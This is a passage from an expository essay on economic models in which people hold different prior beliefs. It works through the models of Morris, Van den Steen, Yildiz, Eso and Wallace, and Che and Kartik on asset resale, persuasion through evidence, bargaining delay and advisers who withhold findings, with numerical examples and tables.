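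Before the first dividend, both investors put the chance of a dividend at 1/2, so they agree on the value of the share. If the first period brings a dividend, the first investor puts the chance of another at 2/3 and the second puts it at 3/4. If it doesn't, they put the chance at 1/3 and 1/4. The second investor reacts more strongly to either result, so she values the share more after good news and the first values it more after bad news. Whoever holds the share today can therefore hope to sell it to the other tomorrow. Morris calculated that at an interest rate of 5 per cent, the prospect of resale raises the opening price 8 per cent above what either investor thinks the dividends are worth.

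He also proved that the premium depends on whether one investor values the share at least as highly as everyone else after every possible history. If so, she ends up holding it and the price equals her valuation. If not, the price is above everyone's valuation after every history. An investor who starts out more optimistic than the rest may not meet this condition, because another who responds more strongly to good news may overtake her. As dividends accumulate, the investors' estimates converge and the premium shrinks towards zero.

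The premium therefore depends on the evidence arriving slowly. If somebody published the true probability before trading opened, the investors would agree and nobody would pay extra for the right to resell. On a scale where the share's price today is 0.54, both investors expect it to be worth 0.50 after such an announcement. An owner who wants to sell therefore has a reason to oppose early disclosure, even if she is as uncertain as anyone about what it would show.

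Morris suggested that the model helps explain why newly listed companies tend to do badly after their first day of trading. Investors in a new company have little past performance to learn from, so their priors matter most then. He cited Jay Ritter's finding that new issues underperformed the market by an average of 17 per cent over three years. The shortfall was 34 per cent for companies less than a year old when they listed and only 4 per cent for companies more than twenty years old. We would expect this pattern if a longer record reduces disagreement. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody measured the investors' priors, and young companies differ from old ones in many other ways that could affect their returns.

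## Gathering evidence to convince a partner: Van den Steen, 2002 to 2010

If Ann and Bob share a project and Bob chooses badly, Ann loses too, so she will pay for evidence that might change his mind before he acts. If she were betting against him instead, she would gain from his mistakes and would not want to correct them before the bet was signed.

In a short 2002 note, *Disagreement and Information Collection*, the economist Eric Van den Steen concluded that partners who openly disagree collect more evidence than partners who agree. His 2008 paper, *Authority versus Persuasion*, restates the reason, which is that each person expects new information to confirm her own prior and thus persuade the other. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik arrived at the same idea independently.

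### The argument

Ann and Bob share a project, and each chooses one action. Each person's payoff depends on how well both actions fit an unknown state. They want the same outcome, neither has private evidence, and both see the result of any test. Their priors have the same shape but different means, so Ann's probability distribution is Bob's shifted along the scale.

Suppose Ann and Bob know there is water under their field but not how deep it is. Ann orders the pipe and Bob orders the pump, and each works best if it suits the true depth. Ann's best guess is 60 metres and Bob's is 40. They will value a test of the depth more than a like-minded pair would, and the proof has four steps.

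1. Without a test, each person orders for the depth they expect. Ann therefore thinks Bob's pump will be wrong by the whole difference between their guesses, in addition to any error in her own guess.
2. A test result pulls both guesses towards the same number, so the two posterior means are closer together than the prior means were.
3. Ann's expectation of her own posterior mean is her prior mean, by the martingale property. In her forecast, then, it is Bob who moves. She expects his choice of pump to improve.
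4. The payoffs are *concave*, meaning that each further metre of error costs at least as much as the one before. Closing half of a large gap therefore saves more than closing half of a small one, and the gain Ann expects from moving Bob grows with their disagreement.

The test also helps Ann choose her pipe. That benefit depends on how unsure she is and is the same whatever her partner believes. The same four steps apply to Bob with the names exchanged.

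### The gain in numbers

The size of each part is easy to calculate when beliefs follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and losses are quadratic, which means that an error twice as large costs four times as much. Measure depth in units of ten metres, so that Ann's prior mean is 6 and Bob's is 4. Give both priors a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The test reports the true depth plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives

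posterior mean = *w* × test result + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

where *w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance) = 0.5.

The variance of each person's belief falls from 1 to (1 − *w*) × 1 = 0.5. The gap between their means falls from 2 to 1 whatever the test result, because each person's new mean is half their prior mean plus the same multiple of the result.

Ann's expected loss from any choice has two parts, the variance of her own belief and the squared distance between the choice and her best guess. If *D* is the difference between the prior means, she expects Bob's pump to cost her 1 + *D*² without the test and 0.5 + (0.5 × *D*)² with it. Subtracting gives

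gain from Bob's decision = 0.5 + 0.75 × *D*²

Che and Kartik (2009) derive this formula for an adviser and a decision maker in *Opinions as Incentives*. They call the first term *uncertainty reduction* and the second *persuasion*. For other variances, the first term is *w* × prior variance and the second is (1 − (1 − *w*)²) × *D*². In the shared project, Ann also gains 0.5 from choosing a better pipe.

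| Difference in prior means | Gain from her own decision | Gain from her partner's decision | Total value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 7.25 | 7.75 |

Ann is equally unsure about the depth in every row. She would pay up to 1 for the test with a like-minded partner and up to 4 with Bob.

Disagreement raises the value of weak tests proportionally more than that of strong ones. If a test is so noisy that *w* is only 0.1, it reduces Ann's expected loss from Bob's pump by 0.1 through uncertainty reduction and by 0.76 through persuasion, compared with 1 and 4 for a perfect test. Even a slight movement by Bob is worth a good deal to Ann, because quadratic losses are steepest when his view is furthest from hers.

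These values also affect how hard people search. Suppose that Ann can get the result with probability *p* through effort that costs her 5*p*². She increases *p* until the marginal cost, 10*p*, equals the value of the test, so she chooses 0.1 with a like-minded partner and 0.4 with Bob. If both partners search for the same result and share it, each relies partly on the other, and each chooses a lower probability, about 0.09 if they are like-minded and 0.29 if they disagree. Disagreement still raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds from 17 to 49 per cent.

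The assumption that the priors have the same shape matters here. Suppose Bob's mean is still 4 but he is surer of it, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. He then gives the test a weight of only 0.2, and Ann's expected gain from his decision falls from 3.5 to 1.76. Ann has more reason to investigate when her partner's opinion is further from hers, but less when he is surer of that opinion.

### How both can expect to persuade the other

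Ann and Bob agree that the test will halve the gap between them, but each expects the other to move. Ann expects the result to be 6 on average, which would leave her at 6 and bring Bob from 4 to 5. Bob expects it to be 4 on average, which would leave him at 4 and bring Ann from 6 to 5. The table shows what each would think of the other's change of plan after seeing the result.

| Test result | Ann's new guess | Bob's new guess | Ann's gain from Bob's change | Bob's gain from Ann's change |
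|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 8 |

If the result is 2, Ann regrets that Bob saw it. She now thinks the water is at 4, which is what he originally planned for, but the test has moved him to 3. However, she thinks such a low result is unlikely. Weighted by the probabilities she gives to all possible results, her average gain is 3.5, which matches the formula. Bob thinks low results are likely, and his average gain is also 3.5.

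The persuasion term is therefore subjective. It measures how much Bob's decision improves as judged from Ann's prior. An onlooker who shared Bob's prior would put the gain from his decision at only 0.5. Ann's and Bob's forecasts cannot both be right, since the same test cannot have an average result of both 6 and 4. But each can act on their own forecast, and both will contribute to the cost of the test. Kartik, Lee and Suen later proved, for a much wider class of beliefs and experiments, that people expect evidence to move others towards their own view.

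### Is it really about priors?

Van den Steen showed in the 2002 note that differing priors lead people to collect more information, but he acknowledged that he had not yet ruled out the same effect from differences in preferences or information. Someone who sees two colleagues arguing and commissioning studies therefore cannot conclude from this result alone that their priors differ.

Che and Kartik later proved, in a model with quadratic losses, that a difference in preferences alone does not add to the incentive to collect evidence when that evidence is public.

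Differences in information can also motivate someone to gather evidence to convince a partner, though the case is less clear. Suppose Ann and Bob have a common prior with a mean of 4, and Ann then privately reads a report that raises her guess to 6. She will expect a public test to raise Bob's guess, and she will value the test for that reason. If she can show him the report, that will probably be easier than running the test. If she can't, because it is confidential or he wouldn't understand it, she has much the same motive to run the test as someone with a different prior.

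However, if the two colleagues disagree only because they have different information, they cannot both openly have this motive. By the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem, a disagreement between people with a common prior cannot survive once it is common knowledge. If their priors differ, the disagreement can survive, and both can still want the test after they have discussed everything they know. One could therefore try to tell the two cases apart by letting the colleagues share all their information and seeing whether they still want to pay for a study.

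### Partners who will not move

The fourth step of the proof works only if losses keep growing with the size of the error. Many decisions are all-or-nothing, so losses don't keep growing, and a wide disagreement can eliminate the motive to persuade.

In the earlier example about whether there is any water, suppose that Bob alone decides whether to drill. Ann gets 1 if he decides correctly and 0 if he doesn't. She puts the chance of water at 0.7, and a survey with an accuracy of 0.8 is available.

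- If Bob also starts at 0.7, he will choose as she would, so the survey is worth 0.1 to her, just as if she were deciding alone.
- If he starts at 0.3, he won't drill without the survey but will follow its result. Ann's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so it is worth 0.5 to her. By Bob's own prior it is worth only 0.1.
- If he starts at 0.1, a "water" result raises his probability to only 0.31, and he still won't drill. The survey is worth nothing to Ann.

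In this example, the value of the survey rises with disagreement and then drops to zero. But even if no result will change a partner's decision, he may still be worth persuading, because people work harder on plans they believe in. Van den Steen built his 2008 model of managers and employees around this effect.

The manager and the employee each make a decision, and the same option, X or Y, is right for both. The manager favours X, the employee favours Y, and both know it. The employee also chooses how much effort to put in. The project succeeds with probability

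α × (1 if the employee's decision is right, otherwise 0) + β × effort × (1 if the manager's decision is right, otherwise 0)

Here α measures the importance of the employee's decision and β the importance of effort. Effort reduces the employee's payoff by β × effort² ÷ 2. If success is worth 1 to the employee, the best level of effort equals the employee's probability that the manager's decision is right.

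Suppose the manager gives X a probability of 0.8 and the employee gives it 0.4. The manager can pay for a public test that is right 70 per cent of the time. The test cannot change the manager's own decision, because even a result in favour of Y would only lower the manager's probability for X to 0.63. But the employee's effort would rise from 0.4 to 0.61 if the test favoured X and fall to 0.22 if it favoured Y. The manager gives a result in favour of X a probability of 0.62, and so expects effort to rise to 0.46 on average. The employee gives that result a probability of 0.46, and so expects effort to stay at 0.40 on average.

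Under the manager's prior, the test raises the second part of the probability of success from 0.32β to 0.39β. If the employee had also started at 0.8, the gain would have been about a quarter as large. The employee would then have worked hard from the start, and the manager would have had little reason to run the test.

Managers can also give orders, which Van den Steen modelled as a penalty for disobeying. In the example, the employee obeys if the penalty is at least 0.2α. A test that favours Y strengthens the employee's belief in Y, and the penalty must then be at least 0.56α. A manager whose authority lies between those levels could have had X carried out without a test, but loses that ability if the test favours Y. Authority and persuasion can also support each other, since a test that favours X may make the employee follow an order that would otherwise be too weak.

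Van den Steen's main result was that a manager will spend resources on persuasion in more circumstances as effort becomes more important. The result assumes that effort is worth more on a good plan than on a bad one, which seems reasonable for the work of carrying out a plan. But some effort goes into repairing the damage from poor decisions, and an employee who doubts the plan may put more effort into such repairs. Van den Steen did not analyse this case, but conjectured that the result would be reversed.

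### Why organisations lose the motive

Ann would pay more for a test when her partner disagrees with her, but she would not necessarily choose such a partner. Her total expected loss, from the pipe and the pump together, is as follows.

| Partner's prior mean | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the same as hers | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |

Even if the test is free, she prefers the partner who agrees with her. The test is worth more with Bob because there is more disagreement to reduce, but it removes only part of that disagreement.

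*On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (Van den Steen, 2005) uses this preference to explain why members of an organisation often think alike. When performance depends on good decisions, people want colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect such colleagues to do the right thing. Colleagues also learn from the same experience, so their beliefs converge over time. Van den Steen predicted that beliefs would be most uniform in older and successful firms where employees make important decisions, and among a firm's more important employees. Early hiring has lasting effects, so managers should be most selective about their first recruits.

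Shared learning also quickly weakens the motive to persuade. If Ann and Bob run one test after another, the gap between them goes from 2 to 1, then to 0.67 and 0.5. The persuasion value of each test to Ann falls from 3 to 0.56 and then 0.19, while the value of reducing uncertainty for Bob's decision falls more slowly, from 0.5 to 0.17 and then 0.08. Partners with a long common history therefore gain little from persuading each other, even if they are still somewhat unsure about the world.

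Van den Steen found that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in making beliefs uniform. The example suggests why. Ann sees a benefit in having a like-minded partner who will choose what she would choose, but an outsider with a different prior has no reason to think her choice is right.

Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, set out the benefits and drawbacks of shared beliefs and values in a firm. The benefits are more delegation, less monitoring, higher satisfaction, more effort, faster coordination, more communication and less internal lobbying. The drawbacks are less experimentation and less information collection. The effects on effort and information collection follow from the arguments above, because employees work harder on a plan they believe in and have no reason to gather evidence to convince a colleague who already agrees.

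He applied the theory to mergers between firms whose members share beliefs within each firm but not across the two. Beliefs are less uniform in the merged firm than in either original firm, so the effects of shared beliefs should reverse. The theory predicts that managers will delegate less and monitor more, and that employees will be less motivated and communicate less, but that the firm will experiment more and collect more information.

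A simple example illustrates the size of the last effect. A firm of ten people with a prior mean of 6 merges with a firm of ten people with a prior mean of 4, and the new firm pairs them at random on shared projects. Before the merger, a test was worth 1 to each member of a pair. Afterwards, 100 of the 190 possible pairs disagree, and the average value rises to about 2.6. If the two groups keep to their own projects, the average stays at 1. The prediction depends on whether people who disagree have to rely on each other's decisions.

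Gathering more evidence may not make leaders better informed, because people who disagree may also withhold unwelcome findings. Banerjee and Somanathan (2001), in *A Simple Model of Voice*, had already studied who supplies information to the leader of a group. Che and Kartik cite their work to support the view that open disagreement is sometimes more plausible than a conflict of preferences. In fairly homogeneous groups, Banerjee and Somanathan found that the members furthest from the leader have the best incentives to provide information, and that their information tends to moderate the leader's policy. This fits the idea that people work hardest to inform those whose views they most want to change. In large and varied groups whose leaders cannot identify individual members, they found that little information reaches the leader, and that any communication makes policy more extreme. A large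 merger could produce such a group.

Van den Steen suggested that the predictions in *Culture Clash* could be used to test the theory that culture consists of shared beliefs. It would be most useful to test several of them together. Less delegation after a merger has many possible explanations, including the greater size of the new firm. If spending on research and trials also rose, the combination would be harder to explain in other ways, particularly since merging firms often close duplicate laboratories to save money.

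## Waiting for events to convince the other side: Yildiz on bargaining, 2003 to 2011

Ann can pay for a test that might change her partner's mind. But if events will produce the same evidence anyway, she can wait for it instead and bear the losses from delay. Yildiz used this idea to explain why negotiations take so long. Delay can be expensive. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), a review published in a journal in 2011, cites Princeton University, which spent more than $40 million on its legal defence against the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008.

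### Optimism as an obstacle to settlement

The traditional explanation for such delays is that both sides expect too much. John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and William Landes and Richard Posner applied it to lawsuits in the early 1970s. Suppose a plaintiff claims 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The plaintiff thinks his chance of winning is 70 per cent, and the defendant thinks it is 40 per cent. After costs, the plaintiff expects to gain 60 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 50, so no settlement suits both. They go to court whenever the difference between their probabilities (here 0.3) exceeds their total costs divided by the sum at stake (here 0.2).

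The same argument applies when two people divide a sum of money. Suppose Ann and Bob have 1 to divide and two dates at which to agree. Money at the second date is worth only δ times as much as money now, where δ is the *discount factor*, and if they haven't agreed by then, they get nothing. At each date, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer, which the other can accept or refuse. Whoever makes the offer at the second date takes everything, because the other would get nothing by refusing. The right to make an offer stands for bargaining power, which might come from a sympathetic mediator or a favourable market.

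Ann and Bob each have a probability of making that last offer. Yildiz defines *optimism*, *y*, as the sum of these two probabilities minus 1. Ann and Bob together expect δ × (1 + *y*) from waiting, so talks fail today if

δ × (1 + *y*) > 1

If δ is 0.9 and each thinks he or she has a 60 per cent chance of making the last offer, each wants at least 0.54 today. Those demands add up to 1.08, so they cannot agree.

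### Why lasting optimism does not cause delay

In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) showed that this result depends on having only two dates, using a counterexample with four. Let δ be 0.7, and suppose that Ann and Bob are as optimistic as possible, each certain of making every future offer. We work backwards from the end.

- At date 3, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- At date 2, each expects to get 1 at the next date, which is worth 0.7 now. They cannot agree.
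- At date 1, both know that a refusal means waiting until date 3, and each values that at 0.49. Whoever makes the offer gives the other 0.49 and keeps 0.51.
- At date 0, each expects to get 0.51 at the next date, which is worth 0.357 now. These claims add up to only 0.714, so they settle immediately.

Ann is still just as sure that she will make the offer at date 1, but making it is worth only 0.02 more than receiving it, because Bob is so hopeful about date 3 that she would have to give him nearly half for him to agree. When both sides stay optimistic about the distant future, neither can expect to gain much from bargaining power in the near future.

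The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let *S* be the total that Ann and Bob expect from tomorrow on. If they can agree today, whoever makes the offer gains 1 − δ*S*, the amount that a delay would waste. The total they expect today is therefore 1 + *y* × (1 − δ*S*). If *S* is between 1 and 1/δ, the gain from making the offer is at most 1 − δ, so today's total is at most 2 − δ. That is less than 1/δ, so they can also agree the day before, and so on back to the start.

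A long horizon therefore removes the delay. Suppose δ is 0.99 and each side is certain that it will make every offer. If the deadline is 68 dates away, they wait for it and lose about half the money. If it is 69 dates away, they settle at once.

The theorem covers optimism about shares in a future agreement. Lasting optimism can still keep the two sides from agreeing if each expects a good offer from someone else and plans to take it. With three or more parties, the probabilities they assign to making the next offer themselves can add up to more than 2, and Ali (2006) found that lasting optimism can then cause some delay. Periods when the parties can agree alternate with periods when they wait for the next chance to agree, though the loss from delay disappears as offers become more frequent.

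### A settlement date known in advance

The 2003 theorem also assumes that Ann and Bob learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz dropped this assumption. There is no deadline, and both believe that Ann has the same chance of winning the draw at every date, but they do not know what it is. Each has a *beta distribution* over that chance, which works like a record of imaginary past draws. Ann starts as if she had seen *n* draws and won *a* of them. Bob starts as if he had seen *n* draws of which Ann won *b*, a smaller number. After *t* real draws, of which Ann has won *m*, the probabilities that she will win any later draw are

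Ann's estimate = (*a* + *m*) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

Bob's estimate = (*b* + *m*) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The number *n* measures how firm their priors are. If *D* is the difference between *a* and *b*, their optimism after *t* draws is *D* ÷ (*n* + *t*). Their optimism shrinks as they see more draws, and who won those draws doesn't affect its size.

Let *n* be 4, *D* be 1 and δ be 0.99. Ann starts as if she had won two draws out of four, and Bob as if she had won one. She puts her chance of winning at 0.5 and he puts his own at 0.75, so their optimism is 0.25. If she wins the first draw, Bob's estimate of her chance rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and if she loses, it falls to 0.2. She thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so she expects his estimate to rise to 0.3 on average. Bob expects her estimate to fall by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.45. Each has the same motive to persuade as partners in a joint project,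 but here they are competing for shares and must delay agreement to get the evidence.

In general, each expects the next draw to move the other's estimate by *D* ÷ [(*n* + *t*)(*n* + *t* + 1)]. That draw reduces their optimism by the same amount, so this amount measures how fast they learn.

| Draws seen | Optimism | Expected movement from one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.0179 |
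| 5 | 0.111 | 0.0111 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.0091 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| 95 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The loss from waiting for one more date is (1 − δ) ÷ δ, or 0.0101. Yildiz proved that the parties agree once the expected movement is no greater than this. That happens after the sixth draw, at date 5 (dates start from 0), when their optimism is still 0.10. Yildiz calls optimism negligible when it is too small to cause delay under any pattern of beliefs. Here that means 0.0101 or less, a level their optimism does not reach until date 95. Ann and Bob settle while they still disagree substantially, because neither expects to change the other's mind quickly enough to justify the wait.

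Yildiz gave a lower and an upper limit for the settlement date. The upper limit is

[√(1 + 4*D*δ ÷ (1 − δ)) − 1] ÷ 2 − *n*

which is 5.46 in the example. The lower limit in the 2004 paper is 5, but its proof contained an algebraic mistake. Yildiz corrected it in the review, where the parties are sure to keep waiting only while the expected movement is at least twice the cost. This gives a lower limit of 2.55. Solving the example backwards settles the matter. At date 4, Ann and Bob together value waiting at 1.00015, so no division can satisfy both. At date 5 they value it at 0.9985, and they agree.

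Ann and Bob both know from the start that they will settle at date 5, whatever happens in the draws. Most models of delay rely on private information, and in them delay is not certain, because a bargainer in a weak position may settle at once. Ann and Bob disagree about the terms they will reach. Her share will be about 0.18 if she loses all six draws and 0.73 if she wins them all. Before the first draw, she values her prospects at 0.43 and he values his at 0.65, which adds up to more than the 1 they have to divide.

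By their own priors, Ann and Bob could both do better with a bet. If they agreed at the start to give everything to the winner of the draw at date 1, Ann would value that contract at 0.495 and Bob at 0.743. They wait because in this model they can only offer each other fixed shares. In related work on bargaining over risky assets, Yildiz found that there is always an equilibrium with immediate agreement when the parties can reach every efficient allocation throughout. Some litigants do bet, by signing a contract that sets a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins, and then still going to trial.

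### Firm beliefs and fast learning

Suppose another pair starts with the same optimism of 0.25 but much firmer beliefs, so that *n* is 40 and *D* is 10. This pair is more optimistic than Ann and Bob at every later date. But after the first draw, each expects another draw to move the other by only 0.006, which is less than the cost of waiting, so they settle at once. Greater optimism therefore does not always mean more delay, because delay depends on how much of the optimism the parties expect to disappear soon.

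Ann and Bob take longer to settle when they are more patient. If δ is 0.999 instead of 0.99, they settle somewhere between dates 18 and 27, and their optimism does not become negligible until date 995. As δ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit, but the share of the money they lose by waiting falls to zero.

To see how much real time passes when offers come very frequently, Yildiz let optimism start at *y*₀ and fall to half that level after a time *h*. If people discount the future at a rate *r*, the settlement time lies between

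√(*h* × *y*₀ ÷ 2*r*) − *h* and √(*h* × *y*₀ ÷ *r*) − *h*

or is zero where these are negative. The 2004 paper has 3*r* in place of 2*r* in the lower limit, but the corrected proof supports the tighter figure. The table uses an initial optimism of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Time for optimism to halve | Earliest settlement | Latest settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |
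| 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | at once | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | at once | at once |

Delays are longest when people learn at a moderate speed. If they learn very fast, the evidence soon arrives and further waiting adds little, and if they learn very slowly, they will not wait long enough to see the other side change its mind.

One side can sometimes end a delay by being more stubborn. John Thanassoulis modelled a seller and a buyer who disagree about whether a rival buyer exists. As time passes and no rival appears, both become more doubtful that there is one. But a seller who starts out almost certain of a rival revises that belief so slowly that the buyer may give in at once.

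### Deadlines and the cost of waiting

A deadline has the same effect as a sudden loss of optimism, because nobody expects to make offers after it. If Ann and Bob's optimism about who will make the final offer is 0.2 and δ is 0.99, they will wait up to 18 dates for the deadline. This could explain why many real negotiations end at the last minute. Simsek and Yildiz (2014) found in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* that optimism before an election can delay agreement in a similar way.

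In the review, Yildiz estimates that in bad cases bargainers can lose about 17 per cent of the total by waiting to persuade each other, and about half by waiting for a deadline. Ann and Bob lose about 5 per cent in the example where they settle at date 5.

Yasutora Watanabe's study of medical malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999 is the best evidence that the theory fits real disputes. In his model, both sides receive news about their chances at trial and may wait for it to persuade the other side. He estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96 per cent on average, while defendants put it at 30 per cent. Plaintiffs' actual chance was about 50 per cent. The fitted model gives an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, close to the actual 7.4.

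This supports the theory, but Watanabe inferred beliefs from the data by assuming that the model was right, rather than asking people what they believed. A plaintiff who delayed for some other reason, such as hidden information, could look like an extreme optimist.

### The assumptions behind the result

Ann and Bob can name the settlement date in advance because their priors are equally firm. If Bob were more certain of his prior than Ann was of hers, the same draw would change their beliefs by different amounts, and the date could depend on who won. Yildiz noted that patient people who learn quickly at first would still wait at least a fixed amount of time.

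The result also holds only if learning slows down steadily. Suppose Ann and Bob begin bargaining long before the informative draws start. By the 2003 theorem, they may agree immediately, even though they would refuse to settle if they reached the period when learning is fast.

A third assumption is that each side knows exactly what the other believes. This separates the effect of differing priors from that of private information, which economists had already studied at length. In practice, Ann would gain if Bob overestimated her optimism, because bargainers known to be optimistic get better terms. She might therefore refuse reasonable offers to build a reputation for optimism. Yildiz expected such posturing to lengthen delays further, but his model is too simple to prove it.

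Yildiz also had to explain how people who have lived in the same world could start with such different beliefs and yet learn from a few draws. He answered that learning within a negotiation is narrower in scope than learning from life. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave conditions in 1962 under which shared evidence brings beliefs together, and a narrow negotiation may meet them. General experience can take endlessly many forms, and David Freedman showed in 1965 that when signals have infinitely many possible values, beliefs come together only in exceptional cases. For example, a long record of a judge's rulings may not persuade a plaintiff who thinks her own case is special.

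This explains why priors might differ, but not why each side's prior should favour its own side. Two bargainers with different experiences could just as easily both be pessimistic. Yildiz relies on surveys and experiments for that step. One survey found self-serving bias among the union and school-board presidents who negotiate teachers' pay in Pennsylvania. People also seem to recognise this bias in others but not in themselves, which is how the bargainers in his models behave.

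### Evidence that bargainers can hide

In *Waiting to Persuade*, both sides see the evidence when it arrives. In *Persuasion and Pricing*, Eso and Wallace (2012) studied bargainers who may privately find *hard evidence*, which they can withhold but not forge. A seller has a good that is worth either 1 or 0 to the buyer, and each knows the other's prior. In every period, each has some chance of finding proof of the good's value. The seller reveals proof that the good is worth 1 and hides proof that it is worth 0, and the buyer does the opposite. The seller then names a price.

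The longer the seller goes without producing proof, the more the buyer suspects he is hiding bad news, and the less she will pay. He can ask a high price, which only a buyer with hidden proof would accept, or a lower price that any buyer would accept. If they have a common prior and do not mind waiting, they never trade before the last period unless someone finds proof. As in the no-trade theorem, each has reason to distrust an offer the other is willing to make.

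Differing priors can change this, and a tiny difference in belief can decide whether the two sides settle at the beginning or the end. Suppose the buyer's prior is 0.5 and each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding proof in each of ten periods. A seller with a prior of 0.45 holds out for proof and, if none has appeared by the last period, settles for just 0.26. A seller with a prior of 0.44 settles for 0.39 in the first period.

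A more optimistic seller can also lead to an earlier compromise. He expects more from holding out, so he needs a higher price to settle. But the buyer grows more suspicious with time and will pay that price only early on. If the seller is even more optimistic, there may be no price that both will accept without proof.

Eso and Wallace (2016) revised the model to use a common prior and still found delay. In their example, both sides start with a probability of 0.5 that the good is valuable, have 22 units of time to trade, and each find proof at a rate of 5 per cent per unit. The seller can also keep the good, and if it is valuable, keeping it is worth 0.5 to him. If neither side reveals proof, they settle at about time 3 for a price of 0.46. Each side suspects the other of hiding evidence, and this suspicion alone makes their beliefs differ. A long negotiation is therefore not enough to show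 that the parties had different priors.

The effect of patience might help distinguish the two explanations. In *Waiting to Persuade*, more patient bargainers settle later because they lose less by waiting for events to persuade the other side. In the 2016 model, when time to trade is limited, more patient bargainers settle earlier. Patience makes holding out more attractive to the seller, so the buyer has to offer him a better price, and she will do so only before she becomes too suspicious.

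## An adviser who disagrees works harder and reveals less: Che and Kartik, 2009

When Ann and Bob tested the depth of the water under their field, both saw the result. Often, though, only the person who runs a test sees the result, and she can hide it if it is unwelcome, even from a partner. Che and Kartik found that an adviser whose prior differs from that of the person she advises works harder to find evidence but passes on less of what she finds. Even so, a person who can choose any adviser does better with one who disagrees a little than with one who agrees completely.

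### The model

Suppose Bob alone now decides what depth of pump to order, and Ann advises him. If we measure depth in units of ten metres from Bob's best guess, his prior mean is 0 and hers is *m*, so *m* is 2 if she thinks the water is 20 metres deeper than he does. Both have normal beliefs with a variance of 1, and each knows the other's prior. Each loses the square of the difference between Bob's choice and the true depth, so they would agree on the pump if they knew the depth. Ann is no more skilled than other advisers, so any advantage in choosing her must come from her incentives.

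Ann first decides how hard to search, which determines the probability *p* that she finds a signal. The signal equals the true depth plus random noise. Bob sees neither her effort nor whether it succeeded. If Ann finds a signal, she can show it to him or tell him that she found nothing. The signal is hard evidence, so she cannot alter it, but if she found nothing, she cannot prove that. Bob then orders the pump. He cannot pay Ann based on her effort or her findings.

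If Bob and Ann both see a signal *s*, his best guess becomes *r* × *s* and hers becomes *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *m*, where *r* is the weight they both give the signal (called *w* in the shared project). They still disagree by (1 − *r*) × *m*, whatever the signal. If the noise also has a variance of 1, *r* is 0.5 and the signal halves their disagreement. The remaining disagreement gives Ann a reason to hide some signals.

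### Which signals the adviser hides

Let *m* be 2. If Bob sees a signal *s*, he chooses 0.5*s*, while Ann wants him to choose 0.5*s* + 1. Suppose for the moment that he stays at 0 if she reports nothing.

- If the signal is 1, Bob would move to 0.5 and Ann wants 1.5. She shows it to him.
- If the signal is −1, Bob would move to −0.5 and Ann wants 0.5. Leaving him at 0 is better, so she hides it.
- If the signal is −5, Bob would move to −2.5 and Ann wants −1.5. Leaving him at 0 is worse than letting him overshoot, so she shows it.

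Ann would hide every signal between −4 and 0, because these signals are moderately bad for her view. A signal below −4 would change her own mind so much that she would want Bob to hear it.

More generally, if Bob chooses *a* when Ann reports nothing, she hides the signals between

[*a* − 2(1 − *r*)*m*] ÷ *r* and *a* ÷ *r*

The length of this interval is 2(1 − *r*)*m* ÷ *r*. It increases with their disagreement and falls to zero if the signal is perfect, because they then have nothing to disagree about.

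### What the decision maker infers from silence

Bob knows Ann's prior, so he can work out which signals she would hide. If she reports nothing, she either found nothing or found a signal that was bad for her view, so he shouldn't stay at 0. If he expects her search to succeed with probability 0.57, his best choice after silence is −0.22. But Ann will foresee this and hide a lower interval of signals, which lowers Bob's choice a little more. The adjustments stop when Bob chooses −0.24 and Ann hides signals between −4.48 and −0.48.

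At that point, Bob thinks the probability that a silent Ann is hiding something is 0.33. The signals in the interval average −1.44, and seeing such a signal would have moved him to −0.72. Multiplying −0.72 by the 0.33 probability gives −0.24.

Che and Kartik proved that there is exactly one such stable point for any disagreement and any effort Bob expects. They called Bob's inference the *prejudicial effect*. When Ann says she found nothing, Bob moves away from her opinion, and he moves further if she disagrees with him more or if he thinks she searched harder. His inference is rational and doesn't depend on disliking her or doubting her skill, but it harms her even when she is telling the truth.

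Silence would hurt Ann much more if Bob knew she had a signal. In the 1981 models of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, the listener knows that the speaker is informed and assumes that anything she leaves out is bad for her, so she does better to reveal almost everything. Ann can hide some signals because Bob can't rule out that she looked for one and found nothing.

People may not be as suspicious as Bob. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which one person has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, unless they received repeated feedback.

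We can calculate how much such trust would hurt Bob, using the cost of effort introduced below. If he always stayed at 0 when Ann reported nothing, she would find a signal with probability 0.53 instead of 0.57, and his expected loss would be 0.86 instead of 0.82. His loss would be higher both because he would misread her silence and because she would have less reason to look for a signal.

### What a signal is worth to the adviser

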